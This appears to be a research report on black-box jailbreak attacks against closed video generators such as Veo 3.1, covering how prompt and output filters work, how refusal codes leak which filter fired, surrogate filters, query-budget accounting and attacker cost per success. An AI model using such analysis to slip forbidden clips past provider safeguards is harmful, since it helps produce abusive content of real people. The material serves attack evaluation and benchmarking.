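# Query budgets and surrogate models in black-box attacks on video generation services

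## How a closed video service screens a request

Text-to-video services generate a short video clip from a written description and deliver it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance are closed services, meaning that the operators keep the models and safety checks on their own servers, and outsiders see only the requests they send and the results they get back.

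Every operator forbids some kinds of clip, such as intimate imagery of real people without their consent, and screens requests to enforce these bans. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a forbidden clip past that screening. Many published jailbreaks use search, in which a program repeatedly rewrites the prompt, checks the service's response, and keeps the versions that work better. Search needs many attempts, which is difficult with video because each clip takes heavy computation and providers often charge for it.

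### From prompt to clip

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, write the whole service as three functions, one inside the other:

$$Y = f_{\text{post}}(g(f_{\text{pre}}(X)))$$

Here X is the prompt and f_pre is the prompt filter, which accepts or refuses the text before any video is made. If the text passes, the generator g makes a clip. The output filter f_post then checks the clip, and Y is what the user receives.

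The simplest prompt filters look for words on a list. Others run a classifier over the text, or over an embedding (a string of numbers that represents its meaning), so they can catch a request that uses no listed word. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in repeated steps. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Between Safe Boundaries* that the model does this for all the frames of a clip together, so the output filter has to wait until the clip is finished. A typical output filter then takes sample frames, runs each through an image classifier, and rejects the whole clip if any of them looks harmful.

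According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), text and image classifiers check the input and stop the job if they flag it. After generation, further checks cover the video frames, the audio transcript and a written description of the scene. These checks include classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies.

OpenAI also published test results for its output checks. It took thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming (commissioned attempts to break the product), ran them through a version of the model built to comply with every request, and counted how many unsafe clips the checks caught. The share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. That is a strong filter for any single clip, but about one violent clip in twenty still got through, and the prompts did not adapt to the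 filter's responses, as they would in a search. The checks also blocked some harmless clips, up to 5.4% of them in the self-harm category. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and the API is scheduled to close on 24 September 2026.

Many services lack one of the two filters. Chen and colleagues list PixVerse and Seedance as having both, and Hailuo and Kling as having only an output filter. Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, which anyone can download, have neither.

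*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared Pika, which screened only prompts, with Runway's Gen-2, which screened only finished clips. On prompts that asked for pornography, GPT-4 judged 22.3% of Pika's results unsafe and 0.4% of Gen-2's. On politically sensitive prompts, the figures were 10.6% for Pika and 59.3% for Gen-2, and the researchers attribute Pika's lower rate to its prompt filter recognising political keywords. These results are at most suggestive of what each type of filter catches best, because the two models differ in much besides their filters. For example, none of Gen-2's results on gore prompts were judged unsafe, which the researchers think is probably due to its training.

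### What comes back

In this report, a query is any submission of a prompt, whether or not it produces a clip. Papers differ on what they count as a query. A query can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What an attacker learns | What the provider has computed |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | This wording fails the prompt filter; on some services, also the category of harm | A check on the text |
| Generated but withheld | The wording passes the prompt filter, but the output filter rejected a clip that the attacker cannot see | The text check, a full clip and a check on the clip |
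| Delivered and harmless | The wording passes both filters, but the model did not show what the attacker wanted; the clip reveals how far off it was | The same |
| Delivered and harmful | The attack worked | The same |

A user gets no video whether the service refuses the prompt or withholds the finished clip, but an attacker can learn different things from the two outcomes. A refused prompt is a reason to change the wording, whereas a withheld clip suggests that the wording already passed the prompt filter and that the model may have rendered something close to the request.

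Several providers tell users whether the input or the output was blocked. According to AWS's *Video generation models*, a troubleshooting page for Amazon's Nova Reel, a refused prompt raises an error on submission. If the output filter rejects a finished clip, the job instead ends with the status "Failed", AWS never writes the file to storage, and a message attributes the failure to the content filters. Runway's *Task Failures* lists codes that begin with SAFETY.INPUT or SAFETY.OUTPUT. Google Cloud tells developers using Veo that an error message about policy points to the input, while fewer clips than requested means that a filter blocked some of the output. Its numerical support codes correspond to categories such as violence, hate or celebrity likeness. ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcengine, has a separate error code for input text that may contain violence.

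These messages are meant to help developers whose honest requests a filter has blocked. They do help, but they also remove some of the guesswork for attackers.

Some feedback is less clear. Runway warns that the last part of its codes can be wrong, so a task with no text prompt may come back with a text rejection. Manoila, in *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?*, a help page for the video company Luma, lists both outages and moderation as causes of the same "generation failed" message, so an attacker who sees it cannot tell whether to rewrite the prompt or resend it. A service can also return a fully black video, which Peng and colleagues treat as a rejection by the output filter.

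Refusing a prompt takes the provider less computation than generating a video. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates the extra computation that different filters add. It rates keyword matching as low, a language model that looks for implied meaning in the prompt as medium, and a GPT-4o review of the finished video as high. These ratings are not measurements, and they leave out the generator, which runs on every query that the prompt filter lets through.

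The chance that one query succeeds is a product of three terms:

P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(clip is harmful, given that the prompt passed) × P(clip is delivered, given that it is harmful)

Chen and colleagues give a shorter version with only the two filter terms. The middle term is also needed, because a harmless clip can pass both filters. Raising the first term can lower the middle one, since a rewrite bland enough to pass the prompt filter may no longer lead the model to the forbidden scene. A failure at the first term uses up a text check, while a failure at either of the others uses up a rendered clip, meaning a query that passed the prompt filter and made the service generate a video.

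### Attacking from outside

The target is the service under attack, including its filters. A black-box attack uses only the target's inputs and visible outputs, without access to its weights or filters. Researchers who attack commercial video services generally work under this restriction because the companies give outsiders no other access. Liang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding a prompt that scores below the prompt filter's blocking threshold and produces a clip with at least one frame that scores above a harm threshold. The attacker knows neither the filter's scoring rule nor its threshold and has to infer them from outcomes. Peng and colleagues also limit the number of videos the attacker can request.

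With such a cap, it makes sense to do as much testing as possible elsewhere. A surrogate is any cheaper system that the attacker uses in place of the target to test candidate prompts (rewrites that might go to the target). Peng and colleagues, for example, run Llama Guard 3, a freely available moderation model from Meta, on their own hardware as a stand-in for prompt filters they cannot see. A prompt transfers if the attacker found or selected it on a surrogate and it also succeeds on the target. Transfer is not guaranteed, and the same team reports that the prompts that looked best on text alone often transferred poorly once a video model had to render them.

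The surrogate idea comes from attacks on image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent images to an online classifier that returned only labels, then trained a substitute network on those labels. They altered images until the substitute misclassified them, and the online classifier misclassified many of the altered images too. They trained their substitute on the target's outputs, whereas Llama Guard is a ready-made model that may classify requests quite differently from the filter it stands in for.

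### The test prompts and the judge

Most experiments on video jailbreaks take their harmful requests from T2VSafetyBench, the prompt set that Miao and colleagues published in 2024. The team read the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama 2, surveyed dozens of AI safety practitioners, and settled on 12 categories:

- pornography and borderline pornography
- violence, gore and disturbing content
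- public figures, and copyright and trademark infringement
- discrimination and political sensitivity
- illegal activities
- misinformation
- temporal risk

Temporal risk, which is specific to video, covers clips that are harmful as a sequence even though each frame is harmless on its own, as when a billboard shows an insult a few letters at a time. Later papers usually count 14 categories because they split temporal risk into its three subtypes.

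The set holds 4,400 prompts. Real users of video generators wrote 2,325 of them, which the team took from VidProM, a public collection of 1.67 million prompts. The team kept prompts that a text classifier rated more than 80% likely to be unsafe, then reviewed them by hand. This procedure favours prompts with openly unsafe wording, which are presumably the ones a prompt filter catches most easily. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, and three existing attack methods built for image generators produced the remaining 845.

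This mixture makes attacks hard to compare, because some of the prompts have already been through an attack. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded duplicates and prompts that were not in natural language, then drew 50 per category from the rest, 700 in all. Peng and colleagues use the same numbers but describe a plain random sample. Results reported on "700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench" can therefore come from different prompts in different papers. Results for a single category are also imprecise, because 50 prompts is a small sample. If an attack succeeds on 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with under 4 for the same success rate over all 700.

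The main result reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a clip judged harmful. To judge thousands of clips, researchers use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. Miao and colleagues sampled one frame per second and gave the frames to GPT-4 with the original prompt and a definition of the relevant harm. GPT-4 was told to judge the frames and not the prompt, and it answered yes or no with a percentage. A clip that scored above 50% counted as unsafe. Because the test uses the benchmark's definition of harm, a clip can count as a successful attack without breaking the rules of the service that made it. This seems most likely in loosely defined categories such as disturbing content.

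To check GPT-4's judgments, the team had 60 volunteers watch the full videos, with at least three people per clip. They report an overall correlation of 0.826 between GPT-4's judgments and the volunteers'. The correlation was 0.889 for temporal risk but only 0.682 for illegal activities and 0.602 for disturbing content. GPT-4 rated 73.4% of Pika's clips in the disturbing content category as unsafe, while the volunteers rated 97.8% as unsafe.

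The judge's verdict is an estimate of what human viewers would conclude, and its error varies by category and service. Every attack success rate measured with such a judge includes that error, as well as the sampling error from the small number of prompts.

Later papers have also changed the judge. Peng and colleagues keep the one-frame-per-second procedure but use GPT-5. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o, take a frame every half second, and call the whole clip unsafe if any single frame is. The judge therefore checks about ten frames in a five-second clip. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames, and its errors were independent across frames, it would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless clips. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. Taken literally, the rule also cannot detect temporal risk, where by definition no single frame is unsafe.

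## What counts as a query and what a budget measures

The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that succeeds on 60% of requests after a hundred tries at each may well be weaker than one that succeeds on 50% after five. To compare attacks fairly, researchers set a query budget, B, the largest number of queries an attack may make for one harmful request. However, they do not all count the same thing as a query.

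### Four different counts

Papers on jailbreaks mix up four quantities:

- submissions, including refused ones
- rendered clips only
- calls to the attacker's own models, such as a language model that rewrites prompts or a local filter that screens them
- queries the attacker made beforehand, for example to train a model that predicts which prompts will work

The attack in *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a list of ready-made prompts before sending any. Each prompt it sends counts as one of ten queries, even if the filter blocks it. Peng and colleagues report "video queries" for their attack, BSB, but do not state whether a refused prompt counts as one. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 15 attempts per request, including blocked ones (three fresh starts with five versions each).

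Other budgets have to be calculated. *T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports its budget as 20 rounds of rewriting with five variants. In each round, the attack scores the current prompt and its variants, partly on the videos they produce. Submitting all six prompts in every round would take 120 submissions per request, or 84,000 for the 700 requests in the test. Presumably the search usually stopped early, or not every variant went to the video service, but it isn't clear which from the reported budget.

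Work on language models has the same problem. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) defines the query budget as the total calls to the target and any attacker model per successful jailbreak. This is an average over successes, not a limit. The two kinds of call may cost similar amounts when both models write text, but adding them together makes little sense when one call rewrites a sentence and the other renders a video.

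Queries made in preparation for an attack are the easiest to overlook. Fang and colleagues trained their ranking model on 450 examples of earlier queries but did not count those queries in the budget. Their test covered 70 requests, and their reported averages imply that one pass through it took about 420 submissions. If each training example took one submission, the attack used more queries in preparation than in the test. Those 450 queries would add less than one query per request for an attacker with thousands of requests, but 45 per request for an attacker with only ten.

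The attack by Lee and colleagues learns during the test. It starts with an empty library, saves a summary of each successful approach, and reuses it on similar requests. Every query is counted, but later requests benefit from queries counted toward earlier ones, so the results partly depend on how many requests are in the test and how similar they are. The library doesn't help someone who wants only one clip.

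### Success at a budget and average queries

Let $q_i$ be the number of the first successful query for request i. With n requests, the attack success rate at budget B is

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{\text{number of requests with } q_i \le B}{n}$$

Calculating this for every budget from 1 up to B gives a success-budget curve, which can rise or stay level but never fall. The area under the curve (AUC) is its average height:

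$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\text{ASR@}b$$

An attack that succeeds early has a larger area than one that reaches the same final success rate late.

The other common measure is the average number of queries to first success. Requests that never succeed have no such number, so researchers have to choose one for them.

Suppose an attack tries five requests with a budget of five queries each. Three succeed, at queries 1, 3 and 4, and two never do. ASR@5 is 60%. The curve runs 20%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 60%, so the area under it is 0.40. The average depends on the treatment of the two failures:

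| Treatment of a failed request | Calculation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 6, one more than the budget | (1 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 5 | 4.0 |
| Counts as 5, the queries it used | (1 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 5 | 3.6 |
| Left out | (1 + 3 + 4) / 3 | 2.67 |

All three conventions are defensible if the researchers state which one they used. Leaving out failures makes an attack look best, especially if it fails often. If the attack had succeeded only on the request that took one query, its average would have been 1.0, even though it failed on four of the five requests.

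The attack in the example made 18 queries and got three harmful clips, an average of six queries per harmful clip. None of the averages above measures this.

Fang and colleagues count a failure as one more than the budget, and they report the area under the curve as well. With that convention, the two measures are tied together:

$$\text{average queries} = B + 1 - B \times \text{AUC}$$

In the example, 6 − 5 × 0.40 = 4.0. Each number determines the other, so leading on both is no stronger evidence for an attack than leading on one.

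The attack stops at the first clip the judge flags as harmful, so each extra query adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra frame does. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless clips, and its errors were independent, ten harmless clips would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Some of the rise in measured success at larger query budgets may therefore come from the judge's false alarms.

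### Fair-ASR and the ranking of attacks

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 published attacks on language models the same budget of target calls. Its protocol, Fair-ASR, counts every response an attack obtains from the target, including refusals, blocked responses, responses to warm-up queries and each response in a batch. It logs calls to the attacker's rewriting model separately.

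Some earlier comparisons measured everything in floating-point operations (FLOPs). He and colleagues object that outsiders can only estimate the computation inside a closed model, whereas anyone can count calls. Every black-box attack also has to call the target, while only some use a rewriting model or a judge of their own. They also argue that access to the target is scarce. Providers limit how fast customers can send requests, and they can warn or suspend customers who repeatedly send harmful prompts. Two attacks that use the same amount of computation may differ greatly in this risk.

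The choice of budget can change which attack looks better. Best-of-N repeatedly tries a prompt with random changes, such as altered capitalization. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a language model propose several rewrites, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. One comparison tested both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

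| Target calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP's lead of 34 requests at five calls is more convincing than Best-of-N's lead of nine at 100, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. But a similar crossover appears in their average over five target models on another benchmark, where TAP leads at five calls, the two tie at 30, and Best-of-N leads by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. The crossover does not happen on every model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls.

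Attacks can also rank differently by average queries than by final success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP averaged 16.2 calls and Best-of-N averaged 27.4, with each failure counted as 100. Best-of-N solved more requests in the end, but TAP solved most of its requests sooner. Best-of-N might therefore be the better choice for an attacker limited to 100 calls, but not for one limited to five.

Some attacks make fewer calls to the target by making more calls to other models. In the same team's tests, ReNeLLM reached 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B with one target call per request, after an average of 17.5 calls to its rewriting model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same success rate, but made only about seven rewriting calls. These counts exclude the local filter that ReNeLLM runs on each rewrite.

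How much extra queries help also depends on the target, which a success rate at a single budget can't show. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports results for a newer attack, JSB, at budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40. On five open models, increasing the budget from 10 to 40 raised average success only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, increasing the budget from 5 to 40 raised success from 14% to 31%.

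### What carries over to video

Counting what the attacker sends makes at least as much sense for closed video services, because their computation is just as hidden. Reporting the whole curve of results against number of queries also makes sense, since an attack that looks weak at three queries may look strong at ten.

The test by Fang and colleagues may show such a reversal. At five queries, T2V-OptJail scored 44.3% and DACA, an attack designed for image generators, scored 43.4%. At ten, T2V-OptJail scored 57.1% and DACA scored 61.4%. The test used 70 requests, so the first gap is smaller than one request and the second is three requests, and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

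He and colleagues count every call to the target equally, and acknowledge that this leaves out prices and the length of responses. That simplification is tolerable when every response is text, but not when some queries end in a quick refusal and others in a rendered clip. If two attacks each make ten submissions, and the prompt filter refuses eight from one and none from the other, both have used a budget of ten, but the service has made two clips for one attacker and ten for the other. A video budget therefore needs at least two numbers, one for submissions and one for rendered clips.

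Leaving out refused prompts would not fix this, because refusals still use up quota and may draw attention to the account. They can also make up a large share of the total. In one of He and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attack made 1,580 calls, and the service marked 40.4% of the responses as blocked by a content filter. Excluding those would lower the count to about 940 for the same attack.

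Some services return several clips for one prompt. Fair-ASR would count a batch of four clips as four calls, while counting submissions would give one. Each clip gives the attacker another chance to succeed, so a paper that counts submissions should also report how many clips each submission requested.

The large budgets do not carry over to video either. Best-of-N's average of 27.4 calls comes to almost 5,500 for the 200 requests in the test. Language models can easily answer that many prompts, but rendering thousands of clips to evaluate one attack on one service is much harder. The video attacks by Peng, Fang and Lee and their colleagues stop at nine, ten and 15 tries per request. In Fair-ASR's average over five language models, Best-of-N caught up with TAP only at 30 calls. If video attacks behaved the same way, they would stop well before repeated tries could match a more careful choice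 of prompts.

Randomness is another difference. He and colleagues set their target models to temperature 0, which makes the same prompt give nearly the same answer each time. They try each fixed prompt only once, so an attack with eight prompts makes at most eight calls. A video generator starts from random noise, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Fang and colleagues removed this variation by using the same random seed throughout. On a service that draws fresh noise for each clip, an attacker can resubmit an unchanged prompt, and each resubmission should count as a query.

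### One attack, two query counts

BSB searches for promising prompts in text, has the target render a few of them, and uses the resulting clips to guide the rest of the search. Peng and colleagues report that it needed an average of 2.46 video queries against Google's Veo 3.1. Two months later, Fang and colleagues tested it as one of the baselines for their own attack and reported an average of 8.4, but the two tests differed in almost everything that could affect the number.

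| | Peng and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Veo 3.1, with its own filters | CogVideoX-5B, an open model, with a prompt filter the team added |
| Requests | 700 in 14 categories | 70 in six categories |
| Most tries per request | 9 clips | 10 submissions |
| Clips steer later prompts | Yes | No |
| Success requires | A harmful clip | A harmful clip that matches the request, with harm that lasts |
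| A failed request counts as | Not stated | 11 |
| Success rate | 69.6% | 38.6% |
| Average queries | 2.46 | 8.4 |

The counting rule alone could explain most of the gap. In the later test, BSB failed on 61.4% of requests, and each failure counted as 11 queries. Those failures contribute about 6.8 to the average of 8.4. BSB averaged about 4.2 queries on the successful requests.

Peng and colleagues' average of 2.46 cannot include every failed request at the maximum number of clips. BSB may render up to nine clips per request, in three rounds of three, and it failed on 30.4% of requests. If every failure had used all nine clips, failures alone would have contributed 2.74 to the average. Either the team averaged only over successes, or many failed requests ended early. The first seems more likely, since the second would require nearly every success to come on the first or second clip unless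 failures stopped very early.

If 2.46 covers only successes, it should be compared with 4.2, and feedback could account for the difference. Fang and colleagues gave every attack a fixed list of prompts for each request, so BSB could not use one clip to choose the next prompt. When Peng and colleagues switched off this feedback in their own test on Veo 3.1, the average rose from 2.46 to 5.28 and the success rate fell from 69.6% to 60.4%. Fang and colleagues' design is a reasonable way to compare lists of prompts, but it leaves out the feedback that BSB's designers added to save queries.

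The stricter definition of success seems to matter less. Fang and colleagues also report a looser success rate that does not require the harm to last. On that measure, BSB reached 47.1% after ten queries instead of 38.6%, and the gap at five queries was about the same. If the gap were that wide at every budget, the looser measure would lower the average number of queries from 8.4 to roughly 7.6. Both measures require the clip to match the original request, so the effect of that requirement is unknown.

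The effect of changing the target is harder to determine. Fang and colleagues generated 17 frames per clip, or about two seconds of video. BSB relies on the model to fill in events between a described beginning and end, and a short clip from an older model may leave little room for that. But their system had no output filter, which should have made the attack more likely to succeed.

The choice of requests should also have helped BSB in the later test. The six categories include violence, gore and pornography, on which BSB had succeeded at least 90% of the time against Veo 3.1, and exclude public figures and copyright, on which it had succeeded only 24% and 30% of the time. Harder requests are therefore unlikely to explain the higher count.

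The number of queries per harmful clip gives a more useful comparison. In the first test, BSB rendered about 6.4 clips on Veo 3.1 for each harmful one, assuming that the 2.46 figure covers only successes and that every failed request used all nine clips. In the later test, it made about 20 submissions for each clip that met the stricter definition of success.

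## What one attempt costs in money, time and access

An attack that needs six or twenty queries per harmful clip may cost from a few dollars to a hundred, depending on the model and settings. Google's Veo 3.1, which Peng and colleagues attacked, is a good example because Google sells several versions of it at published prices. Kling, Seedance, Hailuo, Luma and Runway have their own prices and charging rules, so the figures for Veo do not apply to them.

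### The price of a clip

Google charges for Veo by the second of finished video. The table lists prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* as of 29 November 2026, along with the resulting cost of an eight-second clip.

| Model and setting | Per second | Eight-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, 4K, with sound | $0.60 | $4.80 |
| Veo 3.1, 720p or 1080p, with sound | $0.40 | $3.20 |
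| Veo 3.1, 720p or 1080p, silent | $0.20 | $1.60 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p, with sound | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p, with sound | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p, silent | $0.03 | $0.24 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p, with sound | about $0.07 | about $0.56 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 360p, with sound | about $0.023 | about $0.19 |

Gemini Omni is a newer Google model that makes and edits video. Google bills for it by the token, the unit used to measure a model's input and output. Output costs $12 per million tokens, and each second of 360p video takes 1,931 tokens, so a clip costs about 1/26 as much as the most expensive one in the table.

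Google also sells Veo to developers through the Gemini API. On 9 August 2026, it charged the same prices there for Veo 3.1 with sound, but offered no silent option and no free allowance for any video model. Google bills by the second, which confused at least one customer. In the forum post *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a developer complained that a menu listed Veo 3.1 Lite at $0.05 per video, but Google charged $0.40 for one eight-second clip.

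An attacker who only wants some harmful clip can use the cheapest version that will make it. One who needs the quality of the full Veo 3.1 has to pay for that model at least once, and a prompt that worked on Lite might fail on it. Researchers have to pay for whichever model they are testing. One clip for each of 700 benchmark prompts would cost $2,240 on Veo 3.1 with sound and $168 on Lite without sound.

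These prices have been falling. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reported a drop from $0.75 to $0.40 per second for Veo 3, and from $0.40 to $0.15 for Veo 3 Fast. By November 2026, Veo 3 Fast cost $0.10 per second at 720p, so the price of an eight-second clip had fallen from $3.20 to $0.80. Older models aren't always cheaper. Google Cloud still charged $0.50 per second for Veo 2, which makes silent video, but $0.20 for Veo 3.1 without sound.

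Providers also withdraw models quickly, so both prices and attack results soon go out of date. Google Cloud released a preview of Veo 3.1 Fast on 15 October 2025 and scheduled it to be discontinued on 2 April 2026, less than six months later. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026. Veo 3.1 was still on Google Cloud's price list in late November.

### Compared with images and text

The case for testing prompts on a surrogate depends on how much cheaper the surrogate is. The following comparison uses Google Cloud's November prices for three alternatives:

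- one image from Imagen 4 Fast, at $0.02
- one call to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap text model, at about $0.0009
- one call to Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most expensive text models, at about $0.008

The text prices assume 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, roughly a paragraph or two each. For Argon, we use the standard price that takes effect on 1 December, which is twice the promotional price before it.

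| Eight-second clip | In images | In cheap text calls | In Argon calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 with sound, $3.20 | 160 | about 3,600 | 400 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite with sound, $0.40 | 20 | about 440 | 50 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash at 360p, $0.19 | about 9 | about 200 | about 23 |

Text is far cheaper than video in every row, but images are not always cheaper than video. A 4K image from Gemini 3 Pro Image costs $0.24, the same as a silent Lite clip and more than a 360p clip from Omni. Testing on an expensive image model instead of a cheap video model may therefore save an attacker no money.

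Text calls can also cost more than the table shows, because Google bills a model's hidden reasoning as output. If Argon used 3,000 reasoning tokens to assess a prompt, the call would cost about $0.068, and a Veo 3.1 clip would cost as much as 47 such calls. But some of the text work may be free, because in August 2026 the Gemini API had free tiers for many text models, though none for image or video models.

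Having a model evaluate the finished clip adds very little to the cost of an attempt. Google Cloud charges about $0.0003 for eight seconds of video input to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. The judges in the attack papers are stronger and more expensive models, but rendering is still likely to be the main expense.

### Who pays for a blocked attempt

Attackers can probe the filters for free if the provider does not charge for blocked attempts. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return code 200, the standard web code for success, so a prompt refused with an error code is free.

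It is less clear whether a withheld clip is billed, because a Veo job can finish without an error and still return no video. Google Cloud's general rule is that filtered responses "are charged for the input only", and Google lists no input charge for Veo. A withheld clip would be free under this rule, but the rule does not mention Veo. A developer noted in *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a question on Google's forum, that the documentation did not explicitly cover billing for either kind of block.

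The best evidence on whether Google charges for blocked clips is *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, written by a developer using the Gemini API. Google withheld three clips in a row of a harmless historical scene, each time with a message that ended "You have not been charged for this attempt." Each failure still used up one of the developer's ten daily requests. The message attributed the failure to the audio and mentioned "safety filters or other processing issues", so Google may treat clips blocked for their images differently.

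If that is Google's general practice, probing either filter is free, but probing the output filter uses up quota. Google also pays to generate the withheld clips. Other providers could easily have different rules, such as charging for every clip they render.

### Waiting and quotas

According to Google's help page for the Gemini app, archived in April 2026, an eight-second video may take one to two minutes to generate. An attacker working one clip at a time could therefore make 30 to 60 an hour. Sending several prompts at once would be faster, but an attack that uses each clip to improve the next prompt has to wait for each clip to finish.

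For new customers, quotas are a much tighter limit. Tier 1 is Google's lowest paid usage tier for Gemini API projects. In August 2026, Gurkan_Kizilcan reported in *Veo 3.1 Fast returns "Failed to generate video"* that Tier 1 limits for Veo 3 Fast were two requests a minute and ten a day. The developer with the withheld clips also had a limit of ten a day. At that rate, a Tier 1 customer can spend at most $32 a day on eight-second Veo 3.1 clips at 1080p.

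Since June 2026, Google has also limited how much customers can spend in any ten minutes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Google's *Rate limits* gives the limits as $10 in Tier 1, $50 in Tier 2 and $200 in Tier 3. If they apply to video, a Tier 1 customer could buy three $3.20 clips every ten minutes, and a Tier 3 customer could buy 62. At that rate, the Tier 1 customer would reach the daily limit of ten requests within 40 minutes.

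Customers can get past some of these limits by spending more. Google moves projects to higher tiers as the billing account's total spending grows, including spending on other Google Cloud services. An earlier version of Google's *Rate limits*, from July 2025, required $250 of spending and at least 30 days since a successful payment for Tier 2. The terms may have changed, but a customer cannot shorten a waiting period like this by paying more. Blocked attempts, if they are free, would not count toward the spending threshold.

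The limits are much looser on Google Cloud. Its quota for Veo 3.1 Lite prediction requests is listed as 50 "tokens" a minute, which presumably means 50 requests. That would allow 72,000 clips a day, at a cost of $28,800 with sound, so most attackers would run out of money long before they reached the quota. Google Cloud applies quotas to each project and says customers can usually request changes to them.

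Requests can also fail when a customer is within quota. In *Veo 3.1 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED despite low usage*, a customer reported that about 70% of requests failed even though the project was well below its visible limits, and suspected a shortage of capacity. Such failures slow down attackers as well as honest users.

A price of $3.20 matters little to someone with a large budget and a lot to a student, but an account limit of ten requests a day restricts both equally until one qualifies for a higher tier.

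### Expected cost per success

Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Let E be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start:

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E$$

Solving this gives E = 1/p, so the expected cost per success is c/p. The table uses two success rates and assumes that Google charges for every attempt.

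| | p = 5% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 20 | 2.5 |
| Cost on Veo 3.1 with sound, $3.20 a clip | $64 | $8 |
| Cost on Veo 3.1 Lite with sound, $0.40 a clip | $8 | $1 |
| Generation time, one clip at a time | 20–40 minutes | 2.5–5 minutes |
| Quota used at ten requests a day | 48 hours' worth | 6 hours' worth |

The attacker can make the day's attempts in quick succession. If 40% of attempts succeed, the first success would usually come within minutes, and the quota would hardly matter. If only 5% succeed, the average attack needs less than an hour of rendering but uses two days' quota.

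The number of attempts needed can vary widely from these averages. With a 5% success rate, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of all failing. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 45 attempts, which would cost $144 on Veo 3.1 and use five days' quota. With a 40% success rate, five attempts are enough and would cost $16.

If Google charges only for delivered clips, the formula needs another term. Let d be the share of attempts that deliver a clip, harmful or not. The expected cost per success is then

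$$\frac{c \times d}{p}$$

With p at 5% and d at 20%, the attacker still needs 20 attempts on average but pays for only four clips, so the cost on Veo 3.1 falls from $64 to $12.80. If every delivered clip were harmful, d would equal p and a success would cost $3.20 however many attempts it took, because the attacker would pay for no harmless clips. Under this charging rule, a stricter filter can take more of the attacker's time without raising the cost.

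### Why the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are related. A prompt filter that refuses a particular wording will probably refuse it again, so resubmitting it achieves little. Resubmitting a prompt that passed the filter is more useful because the next clip may come out differently. A search that learns from its failures can also become more likely to succeed over time.

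When some requests are harder than others, the average cost per success is higher than the average success rate implies. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 40% of attempts and the other half on 5%. The easy requests need 2.5 attempts on average and the hard ones 20, so the overall average is 11.25 attempts, or $36 on Veo 3.1. Calculating from the average first-attempt success rate of 22.5% would give only 4.4 attempts, or about $14. Easy requests tend to succeed early, so most requests that have failed five times are hard ones, and their next attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time.

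If a request can never succeed, its p is zero and 1/p is infinite. One such request makes the average over all requests infinite unless the attacker gives up at some point. Impossible requests are hard to identify. Some of the 30.4% of requests on which Peng and colleagues' attack failed might have succeeded with more attempts.

Suppose an attacker has 100 requests, of which 70 succeed on 40% of attempts and 30 never succeed. Each attempt costs $3.20, and the attacker cannot tell the two groups apart.

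| Most attempts per request | Requests that succeed | Total attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 65 | about 311 | about $15 |
| 10 | about 70 | about 474 | about $22 |
| 20 | 70 | about 775 | about $35 |

The formula gives $8 per success for the 70 requests that can succeed. Including those that cannot nearly doubles that cost at a limit of five attempts and more than quadruples it at 20. Raising the limit from ten to 20 adds about 300 attempts but almost no successes, because nearly all the extra attempts go to requests that cannot succeed.

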